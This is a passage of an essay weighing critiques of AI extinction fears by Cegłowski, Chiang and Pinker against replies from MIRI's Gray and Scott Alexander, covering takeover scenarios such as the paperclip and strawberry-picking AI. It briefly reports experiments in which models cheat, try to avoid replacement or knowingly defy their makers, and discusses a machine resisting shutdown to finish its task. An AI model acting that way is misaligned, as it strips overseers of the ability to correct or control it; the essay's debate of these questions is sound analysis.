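Crossing the threshold would not by itself produce foom either. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without extra outside inputs, which is a much weaker condition than an overwhelming advantage within days. They also consider a step missing from Cegłowski's story of the joke-telling robot. AI might rapidly improve at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient, without becoming much better at the messier work that matters outside the laboratory. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though narrow advances could lead to broader ones.

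In terms of Gray's doubling times, algorithms that become three times as efficient every year double their efficiency every seven or eight months. At the highest estimate, ten times a year, they double about every three and a half months. These rates are much faster than Cegłowski's talk would lead one to expect, but much slower than his robot's weekend. They also depend on research staffs that have been doubling or tripling every year and a rapidly growing supply of chips, so they are not yet the speed of a machine improving itself alone.

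## Cegłowski's argument that the belief looks like a religion

Cegłowski went beyond the inside arguments, partly because he distrusted his own judgement of arguments. In his twenties he lived in rural Vermont and often drove home at night listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes Cegłowski pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He said in the Zagreb talk that this had taught him how easily he could be persuaded, and that scenarios about AI gave him the same feeling.

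He then asked them to imagine strangers in funny robes at the front door, who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour you cannot find anything wrong with their case. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thought that fear of superintelligence did badly on both the inside view, which examines the claims, and the outside view, which examines the people making them.

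Cegłowski cited in support an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, from the blog Slate Star Codex. In it, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then the critics did, then the replies to the critics, and so on. This ended when he read other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

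### What the charges amount to

Cegłowski then made eleven charges against the believers, some of which are only jokes. For example, he said that Silicon Valley is full of rich men who think they are Batman and that none of them wants to be Robin. This could be true without making any of the six premises less likely. Other charges include claims that evidence could support or undermine.

| Charge | Claim behind it | Kind of remark |
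|---|---|---|
| Batman | Believers fancy themselves as heroes | Jibe |
| Religion 2.0 | The belief satisfies religious needs | Outside-view argument |
| String theory for programmers | Nobody can test the ideas | Outside-view argument that depends on a checkable fact |
| Grandiosity | Enormous stakes make every other problem look trivial | Claim about social effects |
| Megalomania | Fear of a machine takeover gives clever people an excuse to take over first | Claim about social effects |
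| AI cosplay | Believers start behaving like the machine they imagine | Claim about social effects |

Cegłowski's charge of grandiosity includes a serious point about arithmetic. Bostrom had written that if a single teardrop stood for all the happiness in one future life, the tears could refill the oceans every second for an unimaginably long time. Cegłowski warned that people can talk themselves into almost anything by multiplying a number that large by a tiny probability. If 10²⁰ future lives are at stake, for instance, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 100 million lives on paper, which no malaria charity can match. He had heard a similar argument under communism, where the great task of fixing the world always came before ordinary comfort.

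This is a good reason to distrust such calculations, but it doesn't affect the probability of disaster. Not everyone who worries about AI thinks that probability is tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent, if AI reaches human level. A risk that large would justify concern without counting the happiness of vast numbers of future people.

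Cegłowski thought AI cosplay was the most harmful effect of the belief. He said believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be using Bostrom's list of an AI's superpowers, such as hacking and social manipulation, as a checklist for themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who seemed to him entranced by the idea of reinventing the world from scratch. He compared such people to nine-year-olds in a tent, frightened by their own shadows on the canvas. Ted Chiang later made a similar claim, that technologists project themselves onto AI.

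Altman went on to run OpenAI, which makes the choice of example look shrewd, but one career cannot show that the belief causes the behaviour. That would require comparing equally ambitious founders who do and don't hold the belief. In MIRI's reply, Gray doubted that people interested in AI safety differ from other programmers in this respect, but he had no data either. He added that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security based on whether they liked the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. That is fair as far as the premises go, but if Cegłowski is right about the behaviour, it is a reason to worry about who will control a powerful machine.

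### Religion 2.0

Cegłowski called the belief a "clever hack" that lets atheists have the comforts of faith by imagining that they will build a God instead of believing in one from the start. The machine they imagine is omnipotent, omniscient, and either benevolent or the Devil. In his account, believers also say that the matter is urgent and that they need money. He counted four routes to immortality: miraculous medicine, brain scanning, reconstruction of the dead from other people's memories, and backup copies kept by whoever runs the simulation we may be living in.

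Others made the comparison both before and after Cegłowski. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) cites Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", about the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and finds that such visions follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, in which upheaval comes before paradise. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, who trained as humanist clergy, finds digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation.

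The religious pattern fits the optimists better than it fits the paperclip story, which has a catastrophe but no paradise. People can fear AI without expecting it to resurrect the dead. Gray made a similar point about the "basket" of strange beliefs that Cegłowski said came with the fear of AI, such as nanotechnology and the colonisation of the galaxy. Gray granted that such beliefs often occur together, but said that one can worry about AI and still think galactic expansion would mostly be an unprofitable waste.

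If Cegłowski is right that the idea satisfies a religious longing, many people would believe it whether or not it was true, so the fact that clever people believe it would be poor evidence. This removes one reason for believing the stories without giving a reason to think them false. Gray drew a comparison with medicine, which promises to heal the sick, as religion does. One can tell the two apart only by looking at the arguments and the results.

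Anyone who checks old predictions of human extinction will find only failures, because a correct one would have left nobody to check it. This limits how much the record of failed doomsday predictions counts against the concern about AI, though Gray accepted that nearly all the people who made such predictions had been wrong and that many had harmed themselves. The comparison also depends on which group one chooses. Cegłowski chose a cult, while Gray pointed to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Shane Legg at DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, and thought the concern looked respectable even if judged by appearances. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and heads of companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

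Even expert opinion is hard for outsiders to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may convince people who study them, or perhaps only worried people study them. The visitors in robes could likewise say that everyone who has looked deeply into the Upbeaming believes in it.

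### How much the robes should count

An invented example shows how far appearances can move a belief. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds on a claim by how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Imagine a woman who gives a 20 per cent chance to the claim that advanced AI will destroy humanity unless people act. Her odds are 1 to 4. She then learns that the people who make this claim resemble a cult. Let us say that 80 per cent of groups with a false alarm of this kind look like that, and 20 per cent of groups with a true one. The evidence is a quarter as likely if the claim is true, so

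1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

and her probability falls from 20 per cent to about 6. To get back to 20 per cent she needs direct evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. To reach 50 per cent she needs evidence sixteen times as likely, or two independent pieces of the weaker kind.

Those figures overstate the strength of Cegłowski's argument. People with a true warning of catastrophe would also sound urgent, ask for money and talk about the end of the world. If 60 per cent of true alarms and 90 per cent of false ones look cultish, her probability falls only to about 14 per cent. Living in a compound and speaking in unison would separate true alarms from false ones much better, but Cegłowski attributed those traits to the UFO people and never showed that AI researchers had them.

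Gray replied that a cultish appearance suggests the reasoning behind a claim is probably poor, but that someone who has examined the reasoning should disregard the appearance. "Argument screens off evidence from authority," he wrote. People who bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier would-be fliers had been wrong would have lost their money. Gray also imagined a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Mocking the clown's costume would work just as well if he had said 4, while showing that 2 + 2 = 5 implies 0 = 1 works only against the wrong answer.

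The best reply, from Alexander's essay, is that many people cannot examine the reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing to someone as true ones, the fact that an argument convinces them is no evidence that it is true. In the example, suppose a sound argument would convince the woman nine times in ten. Her probability after being convinced depends on how often a clever but unsound argument would also convince her.

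| Clever unsound arguments convince her | Strength of the argument as evidence | Probability if she counts the look | Probability if she ignores the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | ×1 | 6% | 20% |
| 3 times in 10 | ×3 | 16% | 43% |
| 1 time in 10 | ×9 | 36% | 69% |

If unsound arguments nearly always fool her, how the group looks is her only real evidence, and she would be foolish to ignore it. If they rarely fool her, Gray's advice is roughly right, and she can end up thinking the claim more likely than not. For most people, who are somewhere in between, appearances keep some value as a hint about mistakes they may have missed.

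Alexander thought that almost everyone is almost always better off not acting on a strange idea just because the argument for it sounds good. He counted himself a partial exception, since he trusts his own reasoning in most matters. He was also glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Gray worried that outside-view arguments work too easily against such people. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people using the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone in history could truthfully say so. Missing every such "first" is tolerable when experiments are easy to run and mistakes can be undone, but neither is true of extinction.

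To guard against gullibility, Alexander deferred to people with professorships, while Cegłowski told his listeners not to let the geniuses running their industry talk them into anything. In 2016 the two rules may have led to similar conclusions. Since the 2023 statement they no longer do, because the experts openly disagree, and someone who defers to them will be seriously uncertain about the danger instead of dismissing it. A person who distrusts clever talk should also distrust it from sceptics, because a good speaker can use a story, such as the one about emus, to talk people out of believing in a real danger, just as one can talk them into believing in a UFO.

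### Fixing the drains

Near the end of the talk Cegłowski quoted a line he credited to John Rich: if everybody contemplates the infinite "instead of fixing the drains", cholera will kill many of us. Cegłowski used the drains to stand for surveillance, carelessness that puts immoral behaviour into automated systems, and people using AI to exploit other people. He thought a crazy idea had distracted the people in charge. Gray, however, expected attention to one danger of AI to draw attention to the others, though neither of them had evidence.

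In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to human existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first study, participants then rated what AI could cause. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, and in the third they rated all three. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

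The existential headlines changed the average ratings by these amounts. An asterisk marks the changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
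| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings of present harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.051). The third study was larger and did not reproduce the result. A calculation from its published P value suggests that there could still have been a fall of roughly 0.2 points, but that one of 0.4 is unlikely. In every group of that study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

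That is good evidence against a simple psychological version of Cegłowski's claim, but it has much less bearing on the version he put forward, which was about the people who run the industry. Participants saw a few headlines once and could rate every danger as serious without having to choose among them, as a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget must.

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that talk of remote dangers can distract governments from present ones. Governments could in theory deal with both, but they have limited attention and political capital. His main example was the voluntary commitments that AI companies had just agreed with the White House. These applied only to future models more powerful than any then in use, so they largely left out products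 already on sale. Altman, testifying to Congress, had proposed licences for future systems and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. If O'Shaughnessy is right, companies have an interest in talking about remote dangers, and this talk can draw attention away from other issues whether or not anyone sincerely believes it.

Other events that year fit Gray's prediction better. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, a larger grant than in earlier years. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November concerned extreme dangers. None of this shows what governments and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.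 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

Warnings about extinction from AI may not have captured much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, report that these messages have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This gives campaigners a practical reason to talk about these everyday harms, whichever danger worries them more.

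### String theory for programmers

Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He said people build crystal palaces of thought, then climb inside and pull the ladder up behind them. This is the most useful of his outside arguments because it explains how intelligent people could together keep believing a mistaken idea that none of them can test.

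Gray agreed that the difficulty of testing was "a huge problem". He said that aircraft designers rely on theory more than sandcastle builders do because a failed test can kill the pilot, and that the difficulty is most extreme when the risk is extinction. MIRI's remedy was to state ideas precisely enough for others to point out errors. Precision reduces confusion, but a precise theory can still be about machines that nobody will ever build.

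The charge was true of much of the field in 2016, when there were no general-purpose AI systems to study. Researchers can now measure whether a model's errors tend in one direction, as Hägele and colleagues did, or estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, as Cunningham and colleagues did. They can also put a model in a simulated workplace and record whether it cheats or tries to avoid being replaced. These studies bear on goal misspecification, instrumental convergence and self-improvement. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would overpower humanity, because if it would, the test would cause the disaster.

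### The talk's second life

In December 2016 the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow praised Cegłowski's talk on the blog Boing Boing as an "expert puncturing" of the alarmists' arguments. Doctorow had already described the Singularity, the supposed moment when technological progress outruns human understanding, as a spiritual belief system. He added his own political charge that the very rich use the story to make a growing division between themselves and everyone else seem natural and even beneficial.

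The same blog recommended the talk again on 2 June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* The post repeats the talk's lines about Hawking's cat, the nerd Apocalypse and string theory, but doesn't mention Gray's reply or anything AI systems had done in the decade since the talk. It also cuts the last four words, "given our current technology", from Cegłowski's remark about experiments. He was describing the technology of 2016, but the cut makes him seem to say that nobody could ever test the idea.

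Any later statement by Cegłowski about whether he has changed his mind is hard to find.

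## Ted Chiang's comparison with Silicon Valley capitalism

Cegłowski thought that people who fear a ruthless machine start to behave like one. A little over a year later, in December 2017, Ted Chiang suggested the reverse, that ruthless people imagine a machine that behaves as they do. Chiang writes fiction about philosophical questions, and one of his stories became the film *Arrival*. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* is about capitalism and the technology industry's fear of superintelligent AI. He wrote it for BuzzFeed, which had asked a group of writers to consider the forces that shaped 2017.

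### The strawberry-picking AI

Chiang began with Elon Musk, who had told America's state governors that summer that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. In an interview for Vanity Fair, Musk had given the example of an AI assigned to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more of them, and it might decide that the best way to do so is to destroy civilisation and cover the earth with strawberry fields, killing humanity as a side effect. Chiang was therefore answering the popular version of the story, in which a machine carries out an order too well, rather than Bostrom's.

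Chiang wrote that most people find this scenario absurd, but that many technologists believe it, perhaps because they are used to companies that work the same way. In his view, a start-up pursues one goal without regard for the consequences and hopes to grow exponentially until it has destroyed its competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang joked that an AI looking for investors could call the strawberry fields a "long overdue disruption of global land use policy".

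Chiang saw another likeness in the lack of outside control. People who say that humans would simply switch the machine off are told that the question is not who will let the AI act, but who will stop it. Chiang recognised this as a libertarian slogan popular in Silicon Valley. But the stories' defenders have a separate reason to expect the machine to resist, since it could not carry out a task such as picking strawberries while switched off.

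Chiang then turned to what psychologists call insight. A patient has insight if she recognises that she is ill, and more broadly it means seeing the patterns in one's own behaviour. Chiang used to find it odd that the AIs in these stories could solve problems no human could, yet could not step back and ask whether what they were doing was really a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He proposed this ability as the best test of whether an AI is thinking at a human level. The stories stopped seeming odd when he noticed that corporations are machines without insight. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, and they learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

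Chiang concluded that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He argued that technologists cannot think of moderation as a virtue, so they assume that a superintelligent machine would have none. He rejected the more cynical explanation that Google and Facebook spread fear of AI to distract people from their trade in users' data. If they did, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg would have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI". Chiang thought the fears were genuine, but did not think that made the threat real.

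### What the essay claims

The essay contains a diagnosis, an objection and a political claim, and Chiang moves between them so quickly that they are easy to confuse.

Chiang argues that the story appeals to technologists because it resembles the way they do business. This is an outside-view argument, about why people believe the story. If he is right, Musk's belief in the story is poor evidence for it, but each of its premises is as likely to be true as before.

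The objection is that a mind clever enough to take over the world would reconsider covering it with strawberries. If so, orthogonality is much less likely, at least for minds that can examine themselves.

Chiang's political claim is that corporate power is what people should worry about now. He worried about Google because hardly anyone could run a business online without its services, not because of DeepMind, its AI research division. He also worried that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust law because they did not raise prices for consumers. Both concerns could be justified whether or not an AI will one day destroy humanity.

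Chiang also made a smaller point about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became the world's best Go player in days by playing against itself. He said its methods were no use for physical tasks, and that no robot was close to walking into a stranger's kitchen and scrambling eggs. Like Cegłowski's joke-telling robot, this example casts doubt on the idea that rapid improvement at one skill brings improvement at everything.

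### Alexander's black holes

Scott Alexander, whose essay on distrusting clever arguments Cegłowski had cited, replied within weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble imagined superintelligences, since both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. But he objected to using the resemblance as evidence that AI fears are absurd. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the *real* fusion power plants and that there will therefore be no others.

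Alexander then parodied Chiang's diagnosis. In the parody, superstar physicists such as Einstein help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. So when Einstein imagines outer space, he thinks of super-stars that suck up everything around them, and black holes are a devil in the physicists' own image. Alexander did the same for nuclear chain reactions and the double helix of DNA. Since black holes, chain reactions and DNA all exist, the parody shows that a resemblance between a belief and its believers is easy to find even when the belief is true.

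Alexander, a psychiatrist, called this kind of explanation projection and added a warning about it from his practice. A patient says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist suggests that she hates them herself and finds it more comfortable to imagine the feeling in him. Then the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Even if the therapist had been right about the wife's feelings, no one could have concluded from them whether the husband was dangerous.

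Alexander also said that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He added that Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the tycoons did. He compared Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities talk about it and some of them have behaved badly.

The dates support Alexander, since Yudkowsky's message and Bostrom's paper are both from 2003, long before Musk took up the subject. This refutes the claim that Silicon Valley created the devil, but the devil could still appeal to Silicon Valley, because a founder might find an Oxford philosopher's idea convincing when it reminds him of his own company.

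If running a ruthless company makes people imagine merciless machines, as Chiang argues, then the most ruthless founders should be the most afraid of AI. His own essay contains a counterexample. Facebook is one of his main examples of a company that broke things without caring about the consequences, yet he relies on Zuckerberg's complacency about AI to show that the fears are sincere. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why academics like Hawking and Chalmers, who never ran such a company, were worried. These few examples don't settle the matter, but Chiang supported his diagnosis with only two, Musk and Bill Gates.

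### Whether Alexander missed the point

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had. One of them, komponisto, wrote under the post that Chiang's argument was really about capitalism, which is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, the comparison doesn't count against the danger of AI, because Chiang thinks capitalism is harmful. Another reader suggested worrying about both. Much of the press also read the essay as political. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) named "predatory capitalism" as the destroyer, although Chiang had ended by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

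The readers were right about the political claim, which the black-hole parody doesn't affect. But besides criticising capitalism, Chiang wrote that the sincerity of the fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and he gave reasons to doubt the threat.

A reader called Sniffnoy pointed out that Alexander had not answered those reasons. Alexander replied that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. Sniffnoy then quoted Chiang's argument that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to follow.

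Other commenters took up this argument. One wrote that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead anyone to think most of them are safe. Another said that if he cared only about theorems and had enough power, he would rebuild other people's atoms into more of his own brain. This is almost the same as the Alignment Forum's Riemann hypothesis example. Chiang's mathematician is harmless only if something limits the resources it will take for its work, and Chiang does not say what would. But he was right that a vague concept gives no more reason to expect the strawberry fields than the genie, so the defenders need separate evidence about which kinds of AI people are likely to build.

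### Reconsidering a goal

The argument from insight is more serious, and Alexander's post deals with it only in passing. The argument's first step is that any mind that can outthink humanity can also step back and examine what it is doing. The second is that if such a mind examines a plan to cover the earth with strawberries, it will give up the plan.

The defenders can accept the first step. A machine that never examined its own plans would keep repeating its mistakes, and people wouldn't expect a superintelligence to do that.

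The second step requires a standard for judging the plan. A machine whose only goal is more strawberries is like Gray's paperclip agent, which could understand the case for poetry and still build the factory. It may know that its plan is bad for people, but this will change its behaviour only if it already gives some weight to people's good when it chooses. Chiang wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that the strawberry fields aren't in "its or anyone else's best interests". He is right about everyone else, but the dispute is over what would be in the machine's own interests.

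People easily overlook the need for a standard because they have so many. A lawyer who works every weekend may change her life when a friend tells her that her children hardly know her. She already loved her children but was neglecting that love, so the friend only had to remind her of one thing she wanted that conflicted with another. Chiang's examples of wake-up calls, from friends, family and therapists, work the same way. A machine that wanted only strawberries would have no neglected wish to be reminded of.

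Sniffnoy also mentioned Yudkowsky's example of evolution, in which humans have insight but it doesn't change their behaviour. Biologists understand exactly what natural selection favoured, and they still use contraception. A machine could understand its programmers' intentions equally well and still not act on them.

The disagreement is therefore about where the machine's standard would come from. It might come from reason, in which case any mind that thinks clearly enough would see that some things are wrong and be moved to avoid them. Chiang gives no argument for this view, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

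Training might also give language models the mixture of competing values that allows people to reconsider, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people having second thoughts. The argument from insight would then be much stronger for them than for Musk's strawberry picker. Experiments can test this, and in some of them models recognise that they are going against their makers' intentions and do it anyway.

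### Companies that know better

Chiang's observation about corporations also weakens his objection. He had found it odd that something could be very capable and never ask whether what it was doing was a good idea, but he then described corporations as behaving this way. If corporations can be powerful without insight, an AI might be too. Failing Chiang's test of human-level thinking would not make such an AI less dangerous.

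Alexander made a similar argument about Facebook. In his account, Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because it consists entirely of human beings who know this, but it has no incentive to act on it. He expected superintelligences to be in much the same position. MIRI had argued that a machine could understand morality without obeying it, and Facebook is a familiar example of an organisation that does this.

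An invented example shows how this can happen without any villains. Ten firms of equal size share a market. Nine turn down profits that would harm their customers, and grow by 10 per cent a year. The tenth takes those profits and grows by 20 per cent. After twenty years, each of the nine is 6.7 times its original size and the tenth is 38 times, so the tenth firm's share of the business has risen from 10 per cent to nearly 39. The market as a whole has become more ruthless because the ruthless firm grew faster, even though nobody in any of the firms has changed their mind about what is right.

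AI companies face the same pressure. One of Alexander's readers argued that Chiang's concern is part of AI risk, perhaps the main part, because companies that put money first are the organisations most likely to build a self-improving machine. Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, called corporations "slow AI" at about the same time and used them as a model for predicting how computer-based AI would develop.

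Alexander warned against taking the comparison too far. A company depends on employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and it usually acts slowly enough for courts and parliaments to respond. The comparison therefore makes orthogonality and goal misspecification more believable but does not support foom. As another reader objected, any economic system can reward the wrong things, not just capitalism, and systems that rely more on state force may well do worse.

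### Why computers won't make themselves smarter

Chiang had said little about self-improvement in 2017. He turned to it at the end of March 2021 in a New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". The subtitle, which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) reproduces, is more cautious than the title, with the wording that the singularity "will probably never come".

Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports Chiang's conclusion that an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely one examines the idea's hidden assumptions. An important one is that a single mind could do what humanity has done together. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang's essay that largely agrees with him on this point, reports his view that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole, not to individuals.

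People today can do far more than people could a thousand years ago, although their brains have hardly changed, because they inherit writing, mathematics, instruments and other people's discoveries, and use them to make more. Nobody became steadily cleverer by redesigning their own mind. If machines are similar, one that matches a talented researcher just joins the others. If a million people are working on a technology, a machine as good as one of them adds a millionth to the effort, and a machine as good as a thousand adds a tenth of 1 per cent. A machine could easily be better than any single designer and still contribute little compared with all of them.

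This is close to Cegłowski's argument that ability belongs to a civilisation more than to a mind, and Gray's reply to him applies here too. Software can be copied, so a company with enough chips could run a million such machines and double the workforce. The copies might all have the same ideas and get stuck in the same places, which would make them less useful than a million different people. But if they were useful enough, most of the researchers in Chiang's self-improving civilisation could eventually be machines. He would still be right that the improvement comes from the whole civilisation, but there would be no reason to expect a human pace. So far AI is speeding up AI research inside large companies, with people, chips and data all contributing, which looks more like Chiang's picture than like a lone machine rewriting itself.

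In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Olsen reports, Chiang said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us". In his 2017 BuzzFeed essay, he explained billionaires' fear differently, as fear of something as ruthless as themselves. A warehouse worker who expects a machine to take her job is afraid of her employer, and her fear makes sense without projection. But Chiang's later explanation doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who is afraid of a machine that would kill its owners along with everyone else.

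### McKinsey and ExxonMobil

Chiang developed the political claim in another New Yorker essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", in 2023. He proposed thinking of AI as something like a management consultancy, which companies hire to increase their wealth at the expense of workers and customers. He also warned against confusing technology and capitalism with progress, since better tools and richer companies do not automatically improve most people's lives.

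In Chiang's essay, the harm comes from AI that does what its owners want. This can happen even if all six premises are false, so refuting the paperclip and sudden-takeover stories would not remove the danger. The danger also doesn't make those stories less likely, and it may even help bring about the slower paperclip story, because firms that profit from handing decisions to machines have a reason to keep doing it.

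In a January 2025 interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Chiang said he disliked the phrase "the alignment problem", the usual name for the difficulty of giving AI the goals people want. He was not sure it meant anything beyond the old problems of how to be a good person and build a good society. He said large corporations behave much worse than most of their employees, and he did not think solving a maths problem would fix that.

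He then posed a dilemma. Would you want ExxonMobil to have an AI that is better than humans at accomplishing tasks and does exactly what its owner says? And who would buy one that does what is best for the world, even when people tell it to do something else?

The first half of the dilemma is a good answer to anyone who thinks obedient machines would be enough. An AI that seizes power on its owner's orders is pursuing the goal its owner intended, but it still endangers everyone else. Misspecified goals remain just as much of a problem, though, because a machine that obeys nobody could be just as dangerous if ExxonMobil owned it.

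The second half is less convincing, because companies do sell AI with some values of its own. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. Claude is far from an AI that always does what is best for the world, but it shows that customers will accept something between ExxonMobil's perfect servant and a machine that ignores its owner.

Chiang also told Crockett that language models reason no more than a telephone switchboard did, and that recent papers suggested diminishing returns from more data and computing. If reasoning means doing the kind of work that people do by reasoning, the claim about reasoning has held up poorly, judging by Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers. If it means having thoughts the way a person does, such results can't settle whether he was right.

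### Conscience and the smokescreen

Chiang said in the same interview that AI systems also lack preferences and will for the foreseeable future. A chisel does not want to be sharp, even if its owner takes good care of it. The defenders could agree, since their stories do not depend on a machine having preferences in Chiang's sense.

In June 2026 he went further, arguing in an essay in The Atlantic that language models are not conscious. Toohey (2026) recounts the main example in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. When a model is asked for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it writes one, but nobody thinks it has created two conscious conquerors. Chiang argues that if the characters are instead "a helpful AI chatbot and a user", and a human types the user's lines, the chatbot is just as fictional as the model's Caesar. He described Anthropic's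 constitution as a character sheet for a role-playing game.

None of the six premises requires a conscious machine, so the essay neither supports nor undermines the stories. But one passage bears on the argument from insight. La Nación's *Un reconocido escritor de ciencia ficción explica por qué la IA no* reports Chiang's view that emotions need a body. On this view, despair is inseparable from stress hormones such as cortisol, and having a conscience means feeling sorrow or revulsion at the thought of doing something, which is also a physical response. A model has no conscience, though it can describe what a character with one would do.

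In 2017 Chiang expected a superintelligent AI to realise that it should not cover the planet with strawberries. But if conscience requires a body, software without a body could plan very well and know what a decent person would do, yet feel no reluctance to do something else. People who worry about AI fear something very close to this. Chiang could reply that such software would not be truly intelligent, but it would be no less dangerous.

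In the Atlantic essay, Chiang was concerned with responsibility. He wrote that generative AI does enough harm as an ordinary technology, and that people who mistake fluent text for moral capacity will blame the wrong party for that harm. He accused the companies that sell language models of encouraging this mistake.

He made a similar charge at Celsius 232, a literary festival in Spain. According to Gamereactor's *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*, he said science fiction used to be about whether people should let a machine make their decisions, but the question now is whether they should let Amazon make them. He called companies' talk of thinking machines "nothing more than a smokescreen" for increasing their power over people.

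At the festival, Chiang was discussing the suggestion that machines think, perhaps better than their users do, which helps companies sell them. The similar-sounding theory of deliberate distraction that he rejected in 2017 concerned warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and he thought the people who gave those warnings were sincere. Alexander's objection to the earlier essay applies here too, because a company's interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

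## Steven Pinker's charge that the stories refute themselves

Chiang expected a superintelligent machine to see that its goal was foolish, while Steven Pinker thinks it would not have misunderstood its orders in the first place. He argued this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which uses data on health, wealth and violence to show that human life has been getting better. In a chapter on threats to human existence, he accepts that nuclear war and climate change are serious but puts the AI stories among the scenarios he finds "more dubious".

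Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the book, contains most of Pinker's case. He attacks two stories. In the older one, a machine wants to dominate people. In the newer one, a machine grants wishes too literally, like a genie or the god who let King Midas turn his own food to gold. His examples of the newer story are a machine that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, one that puts people on dopamine drips to make them happy, and the paperclip maximizer. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting".

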